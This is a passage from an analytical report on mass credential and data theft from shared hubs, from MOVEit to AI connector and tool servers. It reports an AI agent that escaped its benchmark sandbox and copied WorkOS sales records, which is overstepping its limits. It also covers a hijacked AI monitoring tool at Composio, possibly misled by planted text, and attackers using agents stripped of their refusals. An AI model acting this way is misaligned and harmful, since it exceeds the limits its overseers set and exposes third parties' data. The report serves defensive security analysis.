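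So the fall in payments weakens the claim that mass data theft from hubs is lucrative, but not the claim that hubs cost little to attack per victim. In February 2026 Coveware expected gangs to turn back towards encryption, yet Cl0p attacked Windchill four months later. With 40 victims and the costs assumed above, that wave would have cost 700,000 dollars, half the average MOVEit payment. A gang may reasonably gamble that one rich company will panic, or may already have the flaw and no better use for it. Across the criminal trade, falling payment rates have not reduced the number of attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, another record.

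### Easy to find and all alike

A hub also helps attackers decide whom to attack, a problem that defeats many criminals. Suppose one target in 10,000 would yield a profit, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. Herley shows that the attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. Such signs are rare. Even a mammogram, after decades of refinement, is positive only about 14 times more often in women with breast cancer than in women without it. A login page for a file transfer program may be an unusually good sign, because it shows which flaw to use and suggests that the owner exchanges files worth protecting.

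*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that in an ordinary mass attack, an attacker has to overcome everyone's combined precautions. Learning the name of one customer's dog may open one bank account, but learning a million dogs' names costs more than the accounts are worth. When a thousand organisations run the same flawed program, however, one discovery defeats all their precautions at once.

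Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, had made this argument about Microsoft Windows, which then had about 94 per cent of the American consumer market. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because the next computer they reached was likely to run the same software. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that works on the spares too. Geer and colleagues therefore recommended more diverse software. In 2006 Microsoft announced that its next version of Windows would scramble the layout of code so that copies would differ. Geer told CIO Insight (*IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006) that he felt "total vindication".

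Two things limit the comparison with file transfer software. None of the products Cl0p attacked came near a monopoly, and Windchill had fewer than 100 exposed servers, so uniformity matters well below the scale that worried Geer. Scrambling memory does nothing against SQL injection, which works the same way on every copy. Using different products from different makers would help more, but customers of a hosted service all use one system, so they can't make that choice individually.

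### What a hub stores and what it can reach

Cl0p attacked MOVEit for the files on it. Other hubs hold little worth stealing but can send commands to thousands of other machines. Remote management software is the clearest example, because IT contractors use it to maintain their clients' computers. In July 2021 the REvil gang exploited flaws in Kaseya's VSA, a program of this kind, and used it to install ransomware on computers it managed. Kaseya said fewer than 60 of its direct customers were hit, but through them the attack reached up to 1,500 businesses. The gang demanded 70 million dollars for a single key that would unlock all the victims' files.

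ConnectWise makes ScreenConnect, another such tool, and in 2026 it fixed a flaw in how the program checked digital signatures. NHS Digital's *ConnectWise Releases Security Update for ScreenConnect* rates the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity and repeats ConnectWise's warning that attackers were either exploiting it or more likely than usual to do so. This is evidence of a risk, but not of an attack like the one on Kaseya. ConnectWise's *2026 MSP Threat Report* (2026) finds that intruders now rely less on new flaws and more on valid logins and the contractors' own tools. According to SecurityBrief UK, one such login can open many clients' systems when the contractor sets them all up alike.

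Reach changes the terms of the formula because a gang that controls other machines can encrypt them, and victims who cannot work are more likely to pay. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48 per cent of organisations whose data the attackers had encrypted paid the ransom, compared with Coveware's figure of 2.5 per cent for MOVEit. The surveys differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Encryption usually takes weeks of skilled work inside each network, which raises c. REvil avoided that work because VSA installed the ransomware.

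Agent connectors resemble Kaseya more than MOVEit. Many store little data themselves, but they hold tokens that give access to mail, code and sales records in other systems. A thief can copy that data and extort its owners, or use what it contains in further attacks, which would be worthwhile even if nobody paid a ransom. But the thief has to use the tokens before anyone revokes them.

### The confused deputy

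An attacker can sometimes use a hub's access without stealing any credential, by tricking a program that already has permission into acting for them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story of this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

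The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it, but became dangerous when they later gave the compiler permission to write in that directory. "The compiler serves two masters", Hardy wrote, and it had no way to indicate which one it was acting for. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two permissions, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give it one for the billing file because he did not have one.

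SQL injection works in a similar way, since the database runs a stranger's text with the application's authority. A tool server that uses one API key for a whole organisation can make the same mistake and fetch for a junior employee what only a director should see. An agent is a harder case because a language model reads the employee's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text, whereas Hardy's compiler received the file name and its own permission through separate routes. Capabilities would not stop the model from being misled, but they would limit the harm. An agent that held a reference only to one customer's emails could not be tricked into sending someone the whole mailbox.

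### Over-broad tokens at IFTTT

IFTTT ("If This Then That") is an automation service that runs rules connecting people's accounts, for example to copy a new photo from one site to another or to turn off the oven when a smoke alarm sounds. It had 11 million users and ran a billion rules a month when Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2018) examined it in *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*. They surveyed seven such services and concluded that each kept its users' tokens in one central system, so a single break-in could expose all of those tokens.

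The tokens also allowed actions that IFTTT itself did not offer. IFTTT had no action that deleted files from Google Drive, because a mistake could be disastrous, but a token with the same scope could delete them. Other tokens could reprogram an electronic chip or stop a home security camera from recording. An earlier version of the work, *Decoupled-IFTTT* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2017), tested all 941 operations at 24 connected services. At 18 of them, the token allowed operations that IFTTT's own functions did not need. The 24 came from the 69 services, out of 297, that the researchers could measure from outside, so the proportion may differ among the rest.

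Fernandes and colleagues gave two causes. The outside services offered only coarse scopes, and IFTTT asked for approval once per service instead of once per rule, to spare users repeated prompts. At 122 of the 128 services whose approval screens the team studied, users had to accept or refuse all the requested permissions together.

Their alternative keeps the broad token on the user's phone. The phone uses it to obtain narrow tokens, each good for one operation in one rule, and gives the central service only those. The receiving service also requires proof that the triggering event happened. The design added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule and cut throughput by 2.5 per cent, but every connected service would have to change its software. It limits tampering with people's ovens and files, but an intruder could still read data as it passes through, and data-theft extortion depends on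 that access.

### The case for centralising

Geer and colleagues also gave an argument in favour of concentration. A society can identify its unique, valuable systems and focus its defences on them, but it cannot put an expert at every desk. The same reasoning favours one well-guarded connector service over hundreds of small firms that each look after their own tokens.

Moving many firms' tokens to one service reduces the expected harm only if the service's risk of losing them is below the firms' average. Suppose 500 firms each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing their tokens, so that on average five lose them each year. If all 500 move to one service with the same 1 per cent risk, the average is still five, but now all 500 lose their tokens at once, about once a century. Better security may lower the service's risk enough, but the service also attracts attackers who would never have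 bothered with any one of the firms. Sophos found that organisations with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped 46 per cent of attacks before encryption or extortion, against 34 per cent for those with 100 to 250. That gap is modest beside a 500-fold increase in what a thief can gain, though the survey compares large companies with small ones and is only weak evidence about hubs.

If the 500 firms all run the same program, their risks are no longer separate, and the hosted service looks much better by comparison, as it did in the GoAnywhere attacks. Centralising is therefore easiest to justify where everyone would otherwise use identical software, and hardest where it collects tokens that nobody would have tried to steal individually.

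The other advantage is bulk revocation. If a connector service tells the mail provider that its tokens have been stolen, the provider can cancel all of them at once. Fernandes and colleagues estimate that the thief can keep using the tokens for the interval between token refreshes plus the time it takes to notify the outside services. They add that someone must notice the theft promptly, and the company must be able to raise the alarm without using the system the intruder controls. Judging how well this works in practice requires evidence from actual thefts. They also considered abolishing the hub and running every rule on the user's own device. That removes the single target, but users lose the reliability and convenience that led them to choose a central service.

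### Six conditions to test

If this theory is right, the following six conditions should be more common among hubs that criminals have attacked on a large scale than among similar products they have left alone. A product that met all six for years without such an attack would count against the theory.

1. **Reachable from the internet.** An outsider can contact the hub without first breaking into a customer's network, which a scan can check.
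2. **Uniform.** An attack that works on one customer's copy or account works on the next with little or no change. Differences in version and settings between installations are evidence against this.
3. **Holding readable data or usable credentials.** Someone who controls the running application can read the files or use the tokens, even if they are encrypted on the disk.
4. **Serving many organisations.** The count should include the customers' own clients, who were most of MOVEit's victims. Windchill suggests that a few dozen organisations can be enough if each is valuable, so no fixed number will serve as a threshold.
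5. **Slow to detect theft.** The thief can finish copying before anyone shuts the hub down or revokes its tokens. Investigators can measure this from logs, by comparing the time the theft took with the time until the first effective response.
6. **Profitable to attack.** The expected gain exceeds the cost of the flaw and of dealing with the victims. This is the hardest to test, because gangs and victims both hide payments, and because spies and thieves who want credentials for a further attack may need no payment at all. The best available sign is whether attackers return to the same kind of product after a wave in which hardly anyone paid.

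## Case reports: services that store many customers' tokens

Unlike a stolen spreadsheet, which a thief can use as it is, a stolen token works only at the service that issued it. Someone who steals tokens from a company that holds them for others must still use them to enter those people's accounts elsewhere. This second stage leaves traces at the issuing service, as requests that appear to come from a trusted partner. Such thefts began before language model agents were widely used, and the early targets were services that software companies used to build and run their programs.

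### Build services, 2022 and 2023

In April 2022 GitHub, where many companies keep their source code, announced that someone had used stolen OAuth tokens to download private code from dozens of organisations. GitHub had issued the tokens to Heroku, which hosts web applications, and to Travis CI, which builds and tests programs automatically. Customers had given both services permission to fetch their code. Nobody had broken into GitHub itself. GitHub believed that the thief was searching the downloaded code for more credentials. Heroku later found that an intruder had copied a database of its customers' GitHub tokens.

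CircleCI, a competitor of Travis CI, lost a wider range of secrets in December 2022. Malware on an engineer's laptop stole a session cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a browser that has already signed in. The engineer had signed in with a second factor, but the cookie let the thief skip that step. Within a week the thief was copying customers' keys and tokens. CircleCI had encrypted them, but the thief took the encryption keys from a running program. As with MOVEit, the encryption did not protect them because the service had to be able to read what it stored. CircleCI learned of the theft from a customer who had noticed odd activity on GitHub.

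### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use to find sales leads. Its maker, Salesloft, let customers link Drift to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift therefore held a Salesforce token for each customer that used the link.

According to Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, an intruder used these tokens to export records from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 August 2025 and at least 18 August. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*) that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, and that the intruder had automated the work with a script. His colleague Tyler McLellan said that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of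 every organisation linked to Drift.

Salesforce said that only a "small number" of its customers were affected. This is compatible with Google's figure of 700, because Salesforce has a great many customers and Google counted organisations that might have lost data. The figure is better evidence of how many accounts the thief could enter than of how many organisations suffered serious harm.

The thief copied lists of users, customer accounts, sales prospects and support cases, then searched them for credentials. Google saw the thief looking for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse data. Support cases were probably a good place to look, since people who report a fault sometimes paste in the password or key that has stopped working. Larsen and colleagues judged that the main purpose was to steal credentials. If they were right, the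 theft had three stages: Salesloft's token gave access to the customers' tokens, these gave access to Salesforce records, and the records contained keys to other systems. When Google published its account, its investigators had not seen anyone use the keys from the records.

The thief also deleted the query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still find out what data the thief had taken. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, and Google said the attacks stopped then.

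Salesloft first said that customers who did not link Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, however, Google reported that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then told all Drift customers to treat every token they had stored in Drift as stolen. Salesloft had understandably looked first at the connection where the thefts were visible, but the thief had access to a store that also held tokens for other connections.

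That September, Salesloft published findings on how the intruder got in. Mandiant found that the intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account at times between March and June 2025 and had downloaded code from it. The intruder later entered the Amazon cloud environment that ran Drift and took the customers' tokens there. The mass theft in August thus followed months of quieter activity, as the MOVEit theft had. The MOVEit attackers had used that time to test a flaw in a product that customers ran, while the Drift intruder was inside one company's systems.

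In November 2025, Gainsight, whose software also connects to its customers' Salesforce records, had a similar breach. Google knew of more than 200 Salesforce accounts that might be affected. People speaking for the ShinyHunters gang said it had used the Drift theft to get into Gainsight. If that is true, one theft of tokens made another possible, but a gang has reason to exaggerate how much it gained from a single theft.

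### Composio, May 2026

Composio resembles the connector services that agents depend on more closely than Drift does. A developer building an agent can use Composio's ready-made connectors to mail, code and office applications instead of writing new ones. The developer's users then approve access to their accounts, and Composio stores the resulting tokens and keys.

The company's bulletin, Composio (2026), traces the break-in of 21 May 2026 to an internal AI tool that monitored the company's systems and reported failed connectors. The intruder tried many combinations of attacks, using patterns generated by a language model, until it gained a foothold in this tool. It then moved to the automated systems that repair broken connectors, which had higher privileges. From there it reached the isolated area where Composio runs its customers' tool calls, and was able to run its own code there.

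Composio does not explain how the intruder took control of the monitoring tool. If planted text misled the tool, this was a case of Hardy's confused deputy, in which a program uses its own authority on a stranger's behalf. The case is less informative about agents if the intruder exploited an ordinary programming flaw. Either way, the intruder gained the access that the company had given automated software so it could repair connectors across its service.

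The intruder took 5,001 GitHub connections, and far fewer of any other kind.

| Connections taken | Number |
|---|---|
| GitHub | 5,001 |
| Gmail | 12 |
| Other applications, customers' accounts | 10 |
| Other applications, Composio's own test accounts | 19 |
| Total | 5,042 |

Composio puts the confirmed thefts at about 0.3 per cent of its active connections. That implies the company held about 1.7 million live credentials for other people's accounts, or between 1.4 and 2.0 million allowing for rounding.

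It is not clear why nearly all the stolen tokens were for GitHub. Composio later revoked tokens for about 100 different applications, so the intruder had many others to choose from. The intruder may have wanted to search source code for credentials that programmers had left in it, as GitHub suspected in the 2022 case. Or the part of the system the intruder reached may simply have been the one that handled GitHub. One of the stolen tokens was Composio's own and gave access to the code for its live service, which would have helped the intruder look for further weaknesses.

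The 0.3 per cent counts only the connections that Composio confirmed as leaked. The intruder probably also had access to a temporary cache of 5,241 of the API keys that developers use with Composio. One key can act for every user of a developer's product. Until the breach, a program with a key could also retrieve those users' access tokens if the developer had switched off a setting that masked them. If the keys had an average of 100 connections each, the cache would have given access to about half a million connections. Composio says that a small number of other users were affected through particular API keys, and that it does not know the full impact.

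The theft was quick. Composio advised customers to check their GitHub activity from 1:05 to 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May, and posted its first bulletin two and a half hours after that period ended.

Composio also discovered that the intruder had used some employees' Gmail tokens to get into secondary systems that let people sign in by clicking a link sent to their email address. Someone who can read an employee's mail may be able to sign in as her at every service that sends such links, so approving a mail connector may put those accounts at risk as well as her messages.

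### One employee's account: Context.ai and Vercel

An attack that came to light in April 2026 shows how much access one person's approvals can give an attacker. Context.ai was a small company whose AI tool connected to users' Google accounts. According to Trend Micro, the attack began around February, when password-stealing malware infected Context.ai. The attackers then took control of the company's Google tokens.

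One of its users worked at Vercel, a large website hosting company. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over that employee's Google work account and used it to take over the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then got into the company's internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it starts, and they often include database passwords and API keys. Vercel let customers mark variables as sensitive, but the ones the attacker decrypted were not marked.

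Vercel's customers lost secrets because of an infection at Context.ai, a company most of them had probably never heard of. In the MOVEit thefts, distant victims lost data because one supplier had passed their files to another, whereas here the chain consisted of permissions. Context.ai could act on a Vercel employee's Google account, that account led to Vercel, and Vercel could read its customers' settings. The employee's stacked access opened a way into her employer's shared custody of customers' secrets, and this did not require her to be an administrator.

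Vercel has not published the number of customers affected. It first described them as a limited subset and later added a small number more. Its wider log search also found a few customer accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to this attack or to Vercel's systems. Context.ai's Google app had hundreds of users across many organisations, and Vercel warned that the theft might affect them too. Few of them have described what they lost.

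### The thefts of October and November 2026

Environment variables became the main target that autumn. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), by two employees of the cloud security company Wiz, lists nine companies that disclosed break-ins in October and three more in the first days of November. The nine run AI models for customers, or host and build software that uses such models, and customers store API keys with them for that purpose. One of the nine, Zeabur, decided to close because of the attack.

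Railway, which builds and hosts customers' programs, has given the fullest account. At 06:50 UTC on 20 October, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the intruder began probing the machines that build customers' programs. Several customers' builds shared a machine, separated by barriers. The intruder found a previously unknown flaw in those barriers and, at 07:28, read a credential that the build machines used for Railway's internal systems.

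Railway had intended that credential only for completing builds, but an internal scheduling system accepted it as a trusted client. The intruder used it to read records of other customers' builds, including some of their secrets. It also obtained a copy of Railway's own code, which showed how the company's other systems fitted together. An alert about unusual requests reached an engineer at 13:58. Railway replaced the credential that afternoon and believed it had contained the attack, but the intruder found a second way in and was not shut out until 09:24 the next morning. By then the intruder had decrypted the variables of up to 100,000 workspaces, which Railway gives as 1.85 per cent of the total.

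Defang, which deploys customers' programs to the cloud, also had a credential that could do more than its job required (Defang, 2026). On 12 November an intruder took over an app that Defang used for testing and used its excess permissions to get into the build system and copy the company's production credentials and main database. Some of those credentials could also be used against customers' GitHub repositories and cloud accounts.

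Northflank, another hosting company, has said much less about its breach of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) gives the company's timeline: an alert from Wiz arrived at 11:43 UTC, and engineers applied a first fix 19 minutes later. KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026), a German report from the next day, quotes the warning sent to customers a little over two hours after the alert: "Assume all environment variables have been decrypted." That evening Northflank said that users had reported strangers using their AI keys. It had not disclosed how the attackers got in or how many customers they reached, so its fast response to the alert does not show how long they had been inside.

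Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks and AI agents for developers, published even less. Its chief technology officer wrote on 1 November that an attacker had read the environment variables of "a subset of organizations" (Allam, 2026, *Security Disclosure*). He did not say how many organizations were affected or describe the flaw, which the company had blocked. Such notices confirm that a theft took place but cannot be used to compare the sizes of thefts.

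Apify, whose customers run automated web tools, reported in *Security incident* (2026) that an intruder used one compromised credential on 9 and 10 November to obtain customers' account credentials and enter their accounts. On 4 December, Voiceflow, a service for building AI chat and voice agents, said that someone had exported customers' project information, which might include API credentials. The notice, reproduced in Pingoru's *Important Security Incident Notification* (2026), described the incident as still active.

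An intruder stole data from customers of Qubole, a data-processing company, without needing any stored customer tokens. The customers had set up roles in their own Amazon cloud accounts and allowed Qubole's account to use them. Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026) found in *Trusted by Default* that between 14 and 26 October, someone with credentials from Qubole's account used this access to enter several customers' accounts, read stored data, collect secrets and test other credentials they found. Even perfect encryption of Qubole's customer records would not have prevented this, because the roles trusted Qubole's account itself. Sentra, a security company, noticed suspicious activity at several of its customers and recognised it as one attack, which a single victim would have struggled to do.

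### AI in the hands of the attackers

Several of these companies think that the attackers used AI agents. Fireworks AI, OpenCode and Warp, all on Wiz's list, reported signs of an "agent swarm". Cooper and colleagues call the defence of Railway a contest of agent speed, and cite Wiz for the view that the attackers used models with their built-in refusals removed. Vercel inferred that its attacker was skilled from the attacker's speed and knowledge of the product. These are plausible judgements from people who watched the intrusions, but a company that has lost its customers' secrets also has an interest in describing its attacker as formidable. Railway reported both speed and large numbers of parallel attempts, which logs can record and which are better evidence than remarks about sophistication.

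The reports also do not establish that one group was responsible. Read and McCarthy found "no single vulnerability or dependency linking these attacks". Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed stolen credentials, Warp blamed a supplier, and OpenCode blamed an old system. In each case, the intruder searched for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models.

### How stolen AI keys pay

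A key to an AI model is worth money to anyone who wants to use the model without paying. A thief can sell the key without persuading the victim to do anything, which avoids the main weakness of data-theft extortion. Railway believes its attacker meant to sell the keys to resellers, whose clients would use them for distillation, the training of one model on another's answers.

Wiz tracked two stolen keys belonging to its customers. Both had been used heavily from one breached company's systems, which is good evidence that the thief got them there. The first unauthorised call came within 30 minutes of the theft, in a one-minute sweep that tested keys from many organisations. For several days the thief made only 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to check that the keys still worked. Then the thief made about 800,000 calls with one key in 30 hours, more than seven a second, until its owner's side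 shut it off. About 90 per cent of the calls succeeded.

Railway's customers incurred charges of roughly 740,000 dollars, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. Spread over 100,000 workspaces, that is about seven dollars each, though most workspaces probably held no AI key and a few lost far more. The total is about half of one average MOVEit payment, on the figures used earlier. The thieves would have earned less than the amount billed, because stolen keys sell at a discount. If they had bought the flaw for 500,000 dollars, Coveware's example price, they might have lost money.

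That suggests that the thieves found Railway's flaw with little effort, or that they expected more than they got. Other secrets in the same store may have been worth more. Read and McCarthy mention an allegation on social media that a thief used keys stored at Railway to take about $371,000 in cryptocurrency. If the allegation is correct, one customer lost half as much as all the AI charges combined.

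### The cases against the six conditions

Two of the six conditions hold in almost all of these cases: the company served many organisations, and it held credentials that its running software could use. Even Context.ai, the smallest, had hundreds of users. A company's size seems to matter less than what its permissions give access to, as Windchill suggested for file transfer.

Being reachable from the internet is a poor guide to which companies get breached, because nearly every cloud company, including all of these, runs online services that anyone can contact. The thieves often got in another way, such as through an engineer's laptop, a GitHub account or a test app. A scan of the internet in July 2025 would have found nothing unusual about Drift. Railway is the clearest exception, because any customer could send it code to build and the flaw was in that build process.

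The condition about slow detection needs a shorter timescale for these services. Composio, Railway and Apify still lost credentials even though they cut off their intruders within hours or days, while Accellion's victims didn't hear from their extortionists for six weeks.

| Service | When the thief was active | When the company acted or knew |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | 8 to at least 18 August 2025 | Tokens revoked on 20 August |
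| Composio | About 8 hours on 21 May 2026 | First bulletin the same day |
| Railway | About 26 hours from 20 October 2026 | Noticed after 6.5 hours |
| Apify | 9 and 10 November 2026 | Noticed on 11 November |
| Defang | About 4.5 hours on 12 November 2026 | Confirmed on 23 November |

Copying a list of keys takes little time, and Wiz saw thieves testing stolen keys within half an hour. A company that notices a theft of files after six hours may still prevent most of the copying. Thieves can finish copying credentials in that time, so the harm then depends on how soon someone cancels them.

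Profit is harder to assess, as the theory predicted. The Drift thief seems to have been collecting credentials for other attacks, and the October thieves had a market for AI keys. Neither needed a ransom, so the falling ransom payment rates that Coveware reports are weak evidence about whether these thefts will continue. Thieves attacked at least a dozen such companies in about five weeks, which is better evidence that someone finds these attacks worthwhile.

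In the file transfer campaigns, the gang attacked hundreds of separate installations one after another through the same flaw. In most of the token thefts, the thief broke into one company once, and could then use one script to query many customers' accounts, 700 of them in the Salesforce case. Customers had no update to install because the flaw was not on their own servers. The thief also could not use the same method against a competitor, since a flaw in Railway's build machines was of no use against Northflank's.

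Under the theory, running different software should have made these companies less attractive targets, because an attacker must find a new way into each one. The October attackers still got in, by a different route nearly every time. One explanation is that each company held enough credentials to make a separate break-in worthwhile. Another is that AI agents have made it easy to look for a new weakness at each target, in which case having different software from one's neighbours protects less than Geer and colleagues hoped. The small haul from Railway favours the second explanation, but, as with Cl0p's campaigns, nobody has published the failed attempts that would test it.

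## Case reports: flaws in tool servers and the code they share

The thieves of October and November 2026 mostly targeted companies that stored their customers' keys. Tool servers have a shorter record, because researchers found the first malicious one in use only in September 2025. Much of the writing about them concerns attacks that could happen. The table separates the number of servers with a weakness from the number of known victims, because the first is usually far larger and the second may not be available.

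| Incident | Confirmed harm | Possible exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Mittwald, 2026 | 56 compromised customer projects | Everyone who used the tool server from 27 October |
| Chainstack, 2026 | Intruder queried the account database | Names, email addresses, password hashes, node credentials |
| Asana, 2025 | None reported | Data of about 1,000 customers |
| WorkOS, 2026 | Agent copied sales and support records | No further exposure reported |
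| MCP launch mechanism, 2026 | No count of victims | More than 200,000 servers |
| MCP Python library, 2026 | None reported; theft shown in a test | Applications that connect to servers they do not control |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Break-ins at decoys; real victims uncounted | About 3,000 gateways visible in February |
| Smithery, 2025 | None known | More than 3,000 hosted servers |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | Hidden copies of users' outgoing email | About 300 organisations, on a rough estimate |
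| Fake servers on GitHub, 2026 | About $49,900 paid into the thieves' wallets | Unknown |

### One company's own server

Mittwald hosts websites in Germany, mainly for web agencies. Its tool server let customers connect an AI assistant to mStudio, the company's control panel. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) gives the timeline that the managing director, Robert Meyer, published in November. An attacker first tested a flaw in the server on 21 October 2026, then opened test accounts and behaved much like an ordinary customer. On 27 October the attacker registered another account and used the flaw within minutes. Mittwald noticed eight days later, on 4 November, and switched the server off.

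The attacker read session tokens but, according to Mittwald, no passwords. Like the cookie stolen at CircleCI, a session token lets a thief skip both the password and the second sign-in factor. David (2026) explains in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* that each token carried the customer's own rights in mStudio, and so gave access to every project that customer could open. An agency may manage websites for dozens of clients, so one agency's token could expose companies that had never heard of the tool server, much as the MOVEit thefts from payroll firms exposed other employers' staff.

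Mittwald counted 56 compromised projects. Some contained traces of someone fetching files, databases or mailboxes, according to *Mittwald gehackt*, an article by Cyberdine Systems, a Swiss company that also sells hosting. Mittwald said it had found no sign that anyone had published customers' data. It revoked all the session tokens and blocked API keys as a precaution. It has not said how many customers' tokens the attacker read, but it told everyone who had used the server since 27 October to assume a compromise. Many more customers may therefore be at risk than those who own the 56 projects. By 13 November the company had not published the detailed report it had promised for that week.

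Meyer believes the attacker used AI tools because some steps in the logs were only seconds apart and would have taken a person much longer. Ordinary scripts are also faster than people, as Martin (2026) noted in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*. Mittwald offered no other evidence and did not immediately answer when Martin asked how it could tell AI tools from scripts.

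On the night before 12 November, attackers struck again through a flaw in the company's public website. Mittwald took the site down and shut off mStudio again, but said it had found no sign of access to its internal systems. The tool server remained offline.

Mittwald's server met most of the conditions for a mass breach. Anyone who registered could reach it, it held usable credentials for many organisations, and the thief had eight days. The theft probably stayed small because few customers had connected an assistant, though Mittwald has not published the number. If so, the same flaw will do more damage as more customers start using such servers, even if attackers don't change their methods.

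Asana, which makes project management software, launched its tool server in May 2025 and found a month later that a bug could show one organisation's data to users at another. Asana took the server offline for about two weeks and said the leak was not the result of a hack. Press reports said it might have affected about 1,000 customers. To use a bug like this for mass theft, an attacker would have to notice it before the company did and find a way to choose whose data the server returned.

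Chainstack runs blockchain computers ("nodes") for customers. The company's statement, reported in EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026), traces a break-in to a test copy of Grafana, a monitoring program, that still had its default administrator password. The intruder used Grafana to reach other internal services, including a tool server that required no credential and had full administrator rights over the development systems. The intruder later obtained machine identities that worked in parts of production and a key to the database network. Chainstack's account, as reported, does not make clear how much of this later access came through the tool server. An internet scan could have missed the server, because the intruder reached it from inside.

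The intruder entered on 26 October and reached production three days later. Chainstack closed the routes on 31 October. It confirmed that someone had queried the account database, and said that names, email addresses and password hashes (scrambled passwords that a thief can sometimes recover by guessing) "may have been" exposed. It found no evidence that the intruder had read the credentials for customers' nodes, but it treats them as exposed because the intruder reached the systems that store them. Customers have to replace these credentials themselves, and according to NewsBTC's *Chainstack Traces Customer Data Breach to Exposed Admin Tools* (2026), the replacement is complete only when they have deactivated the old ones.

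WorkOS sells sign-in software, including for tool servers. Its breach involved an internal application that its sales staff used to look up customers. The application combined records from the company's sales, support and messaging systems, which concentrated access as an MCP server does, though WorkOS does not describe it as one. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* lists four gaps: the application answered requests from the internet, it accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines, it did not limit the rate of requests, and its monitoring raised no alarm. The first unauthorized access was on 25 October. On 30 October someone retrieved records in bulk, and an employee noticed the unusual load on a connected system only after the copying had ended.

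The intruder was an AI agent that escaped its isolated test environment while a security researcher was using it in a cybersecurity benchmark. The researcher contacted WorkOS after reading about the incident. An outside forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to the logs, which strongly supports this explanation. The only evidence that the researcher deleted the data and shared it with nobody is the researcher's own statement. The data included contact details, summaries of sales calls and excerpts from support conversations. WorkOS did not report that it included any customer credentials.

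Chainstack and WorkOS both identified the software as ARTEX, an open-source framework for coordinating language-model agents, and the two intrusions took place on nearly the same dates. No published evidence connects the intrusions. Anyone can download ARTEX, and Chainstack said its finding did not reveal who had operated it. Until the researcher came forward, the WorkOS case looked like another criminal break-in in a month with many. Other intrusions that autumn may also have been experiments that went wrong, so the number of attacks is a slightly unreliable measure of how profitable criminals find these targets.

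An internal tool like the ones at WorkOS and Chainstack could lead to a mass breach only if the company also held other organisations' secrets and the tool could reach them. Many hosting companies and connector services hold such secrets, and their staff presumably want convenient internal tools too.

### Code that many servers share

Researchers have found serious flaws in shared MCP code, and attackers have exploited flaws in a popular program that uses MCP. As of early December 2026, however, nobody has publicly reported a mass theft through the shared code or published a list of victims comparable to MOVEit's.

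The largest exposure estimate comes from OX Security, whose researchers disclosed what they called a "by design" flaw in MCP on 15 April 2026. The host starts a local tool server by running a command from its settings. If an application lets outsiders change that command, they can choose what the computer runs. *The MCP Disclosure Is the AI Era's 'Open Redirect' Moment* (Freestone, 2026) repeated an estimate that more than 200,000 servers were potentially affected. Whether an attacker can exploit any one of them depends on the application around it.

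Freestone, an executive at the data security company Kiteworks, concludes that organisations should enforce permissions where the data is stored, which is close to what his company sells. He may still be right that ordinary security tools would show only a legitimate agent acting for a legitimate user. OX's researchers said that no patch could remove the problem, because it lies in what the protocol trusts. The mechanism is meant to start programs. Progress Software could release a single fix for all MOVEit servers, but here each application's developers have to control who may change the setting.

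The flaw in the official Python library was an ordinary bug, and a fix is available. Developers use the library to build both tool servers and the clients that connect to them. When a client needs to sign in, it asks the tool server which sign-in service to use, and the affected versions did not always check the answer. A malicious server could direct the client to an attacker's service and collect the client's OAuth credentials (The Hacker News, *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials*, 2026). These include the client secret, which works until someone changes it. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, used stolen credentials in a test to obtain a valid access token with all the application's permissions.

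This flaw would be harder to exploit on a large scale than MOVEit's. The Cl0p gang could contact every MOVEit server it found on the internet, while an attacker using the Python flaw has to run a malicious tool server and wait for applications to connect to it. Servers built with the library were not vulnerable, nor were clients that talk only to local servers. Fixing the Python flaw also takes more work than installing MOVEit's fix did. The maintainers released corrected versions on 7 September 2026, but for two of the sign-in methods the update has no effect until the developer also names the expected sign-in service. One version warns developers about this, but Python hides the warning by default. Some developers have probably updated the library and wrongly believe they are safe.

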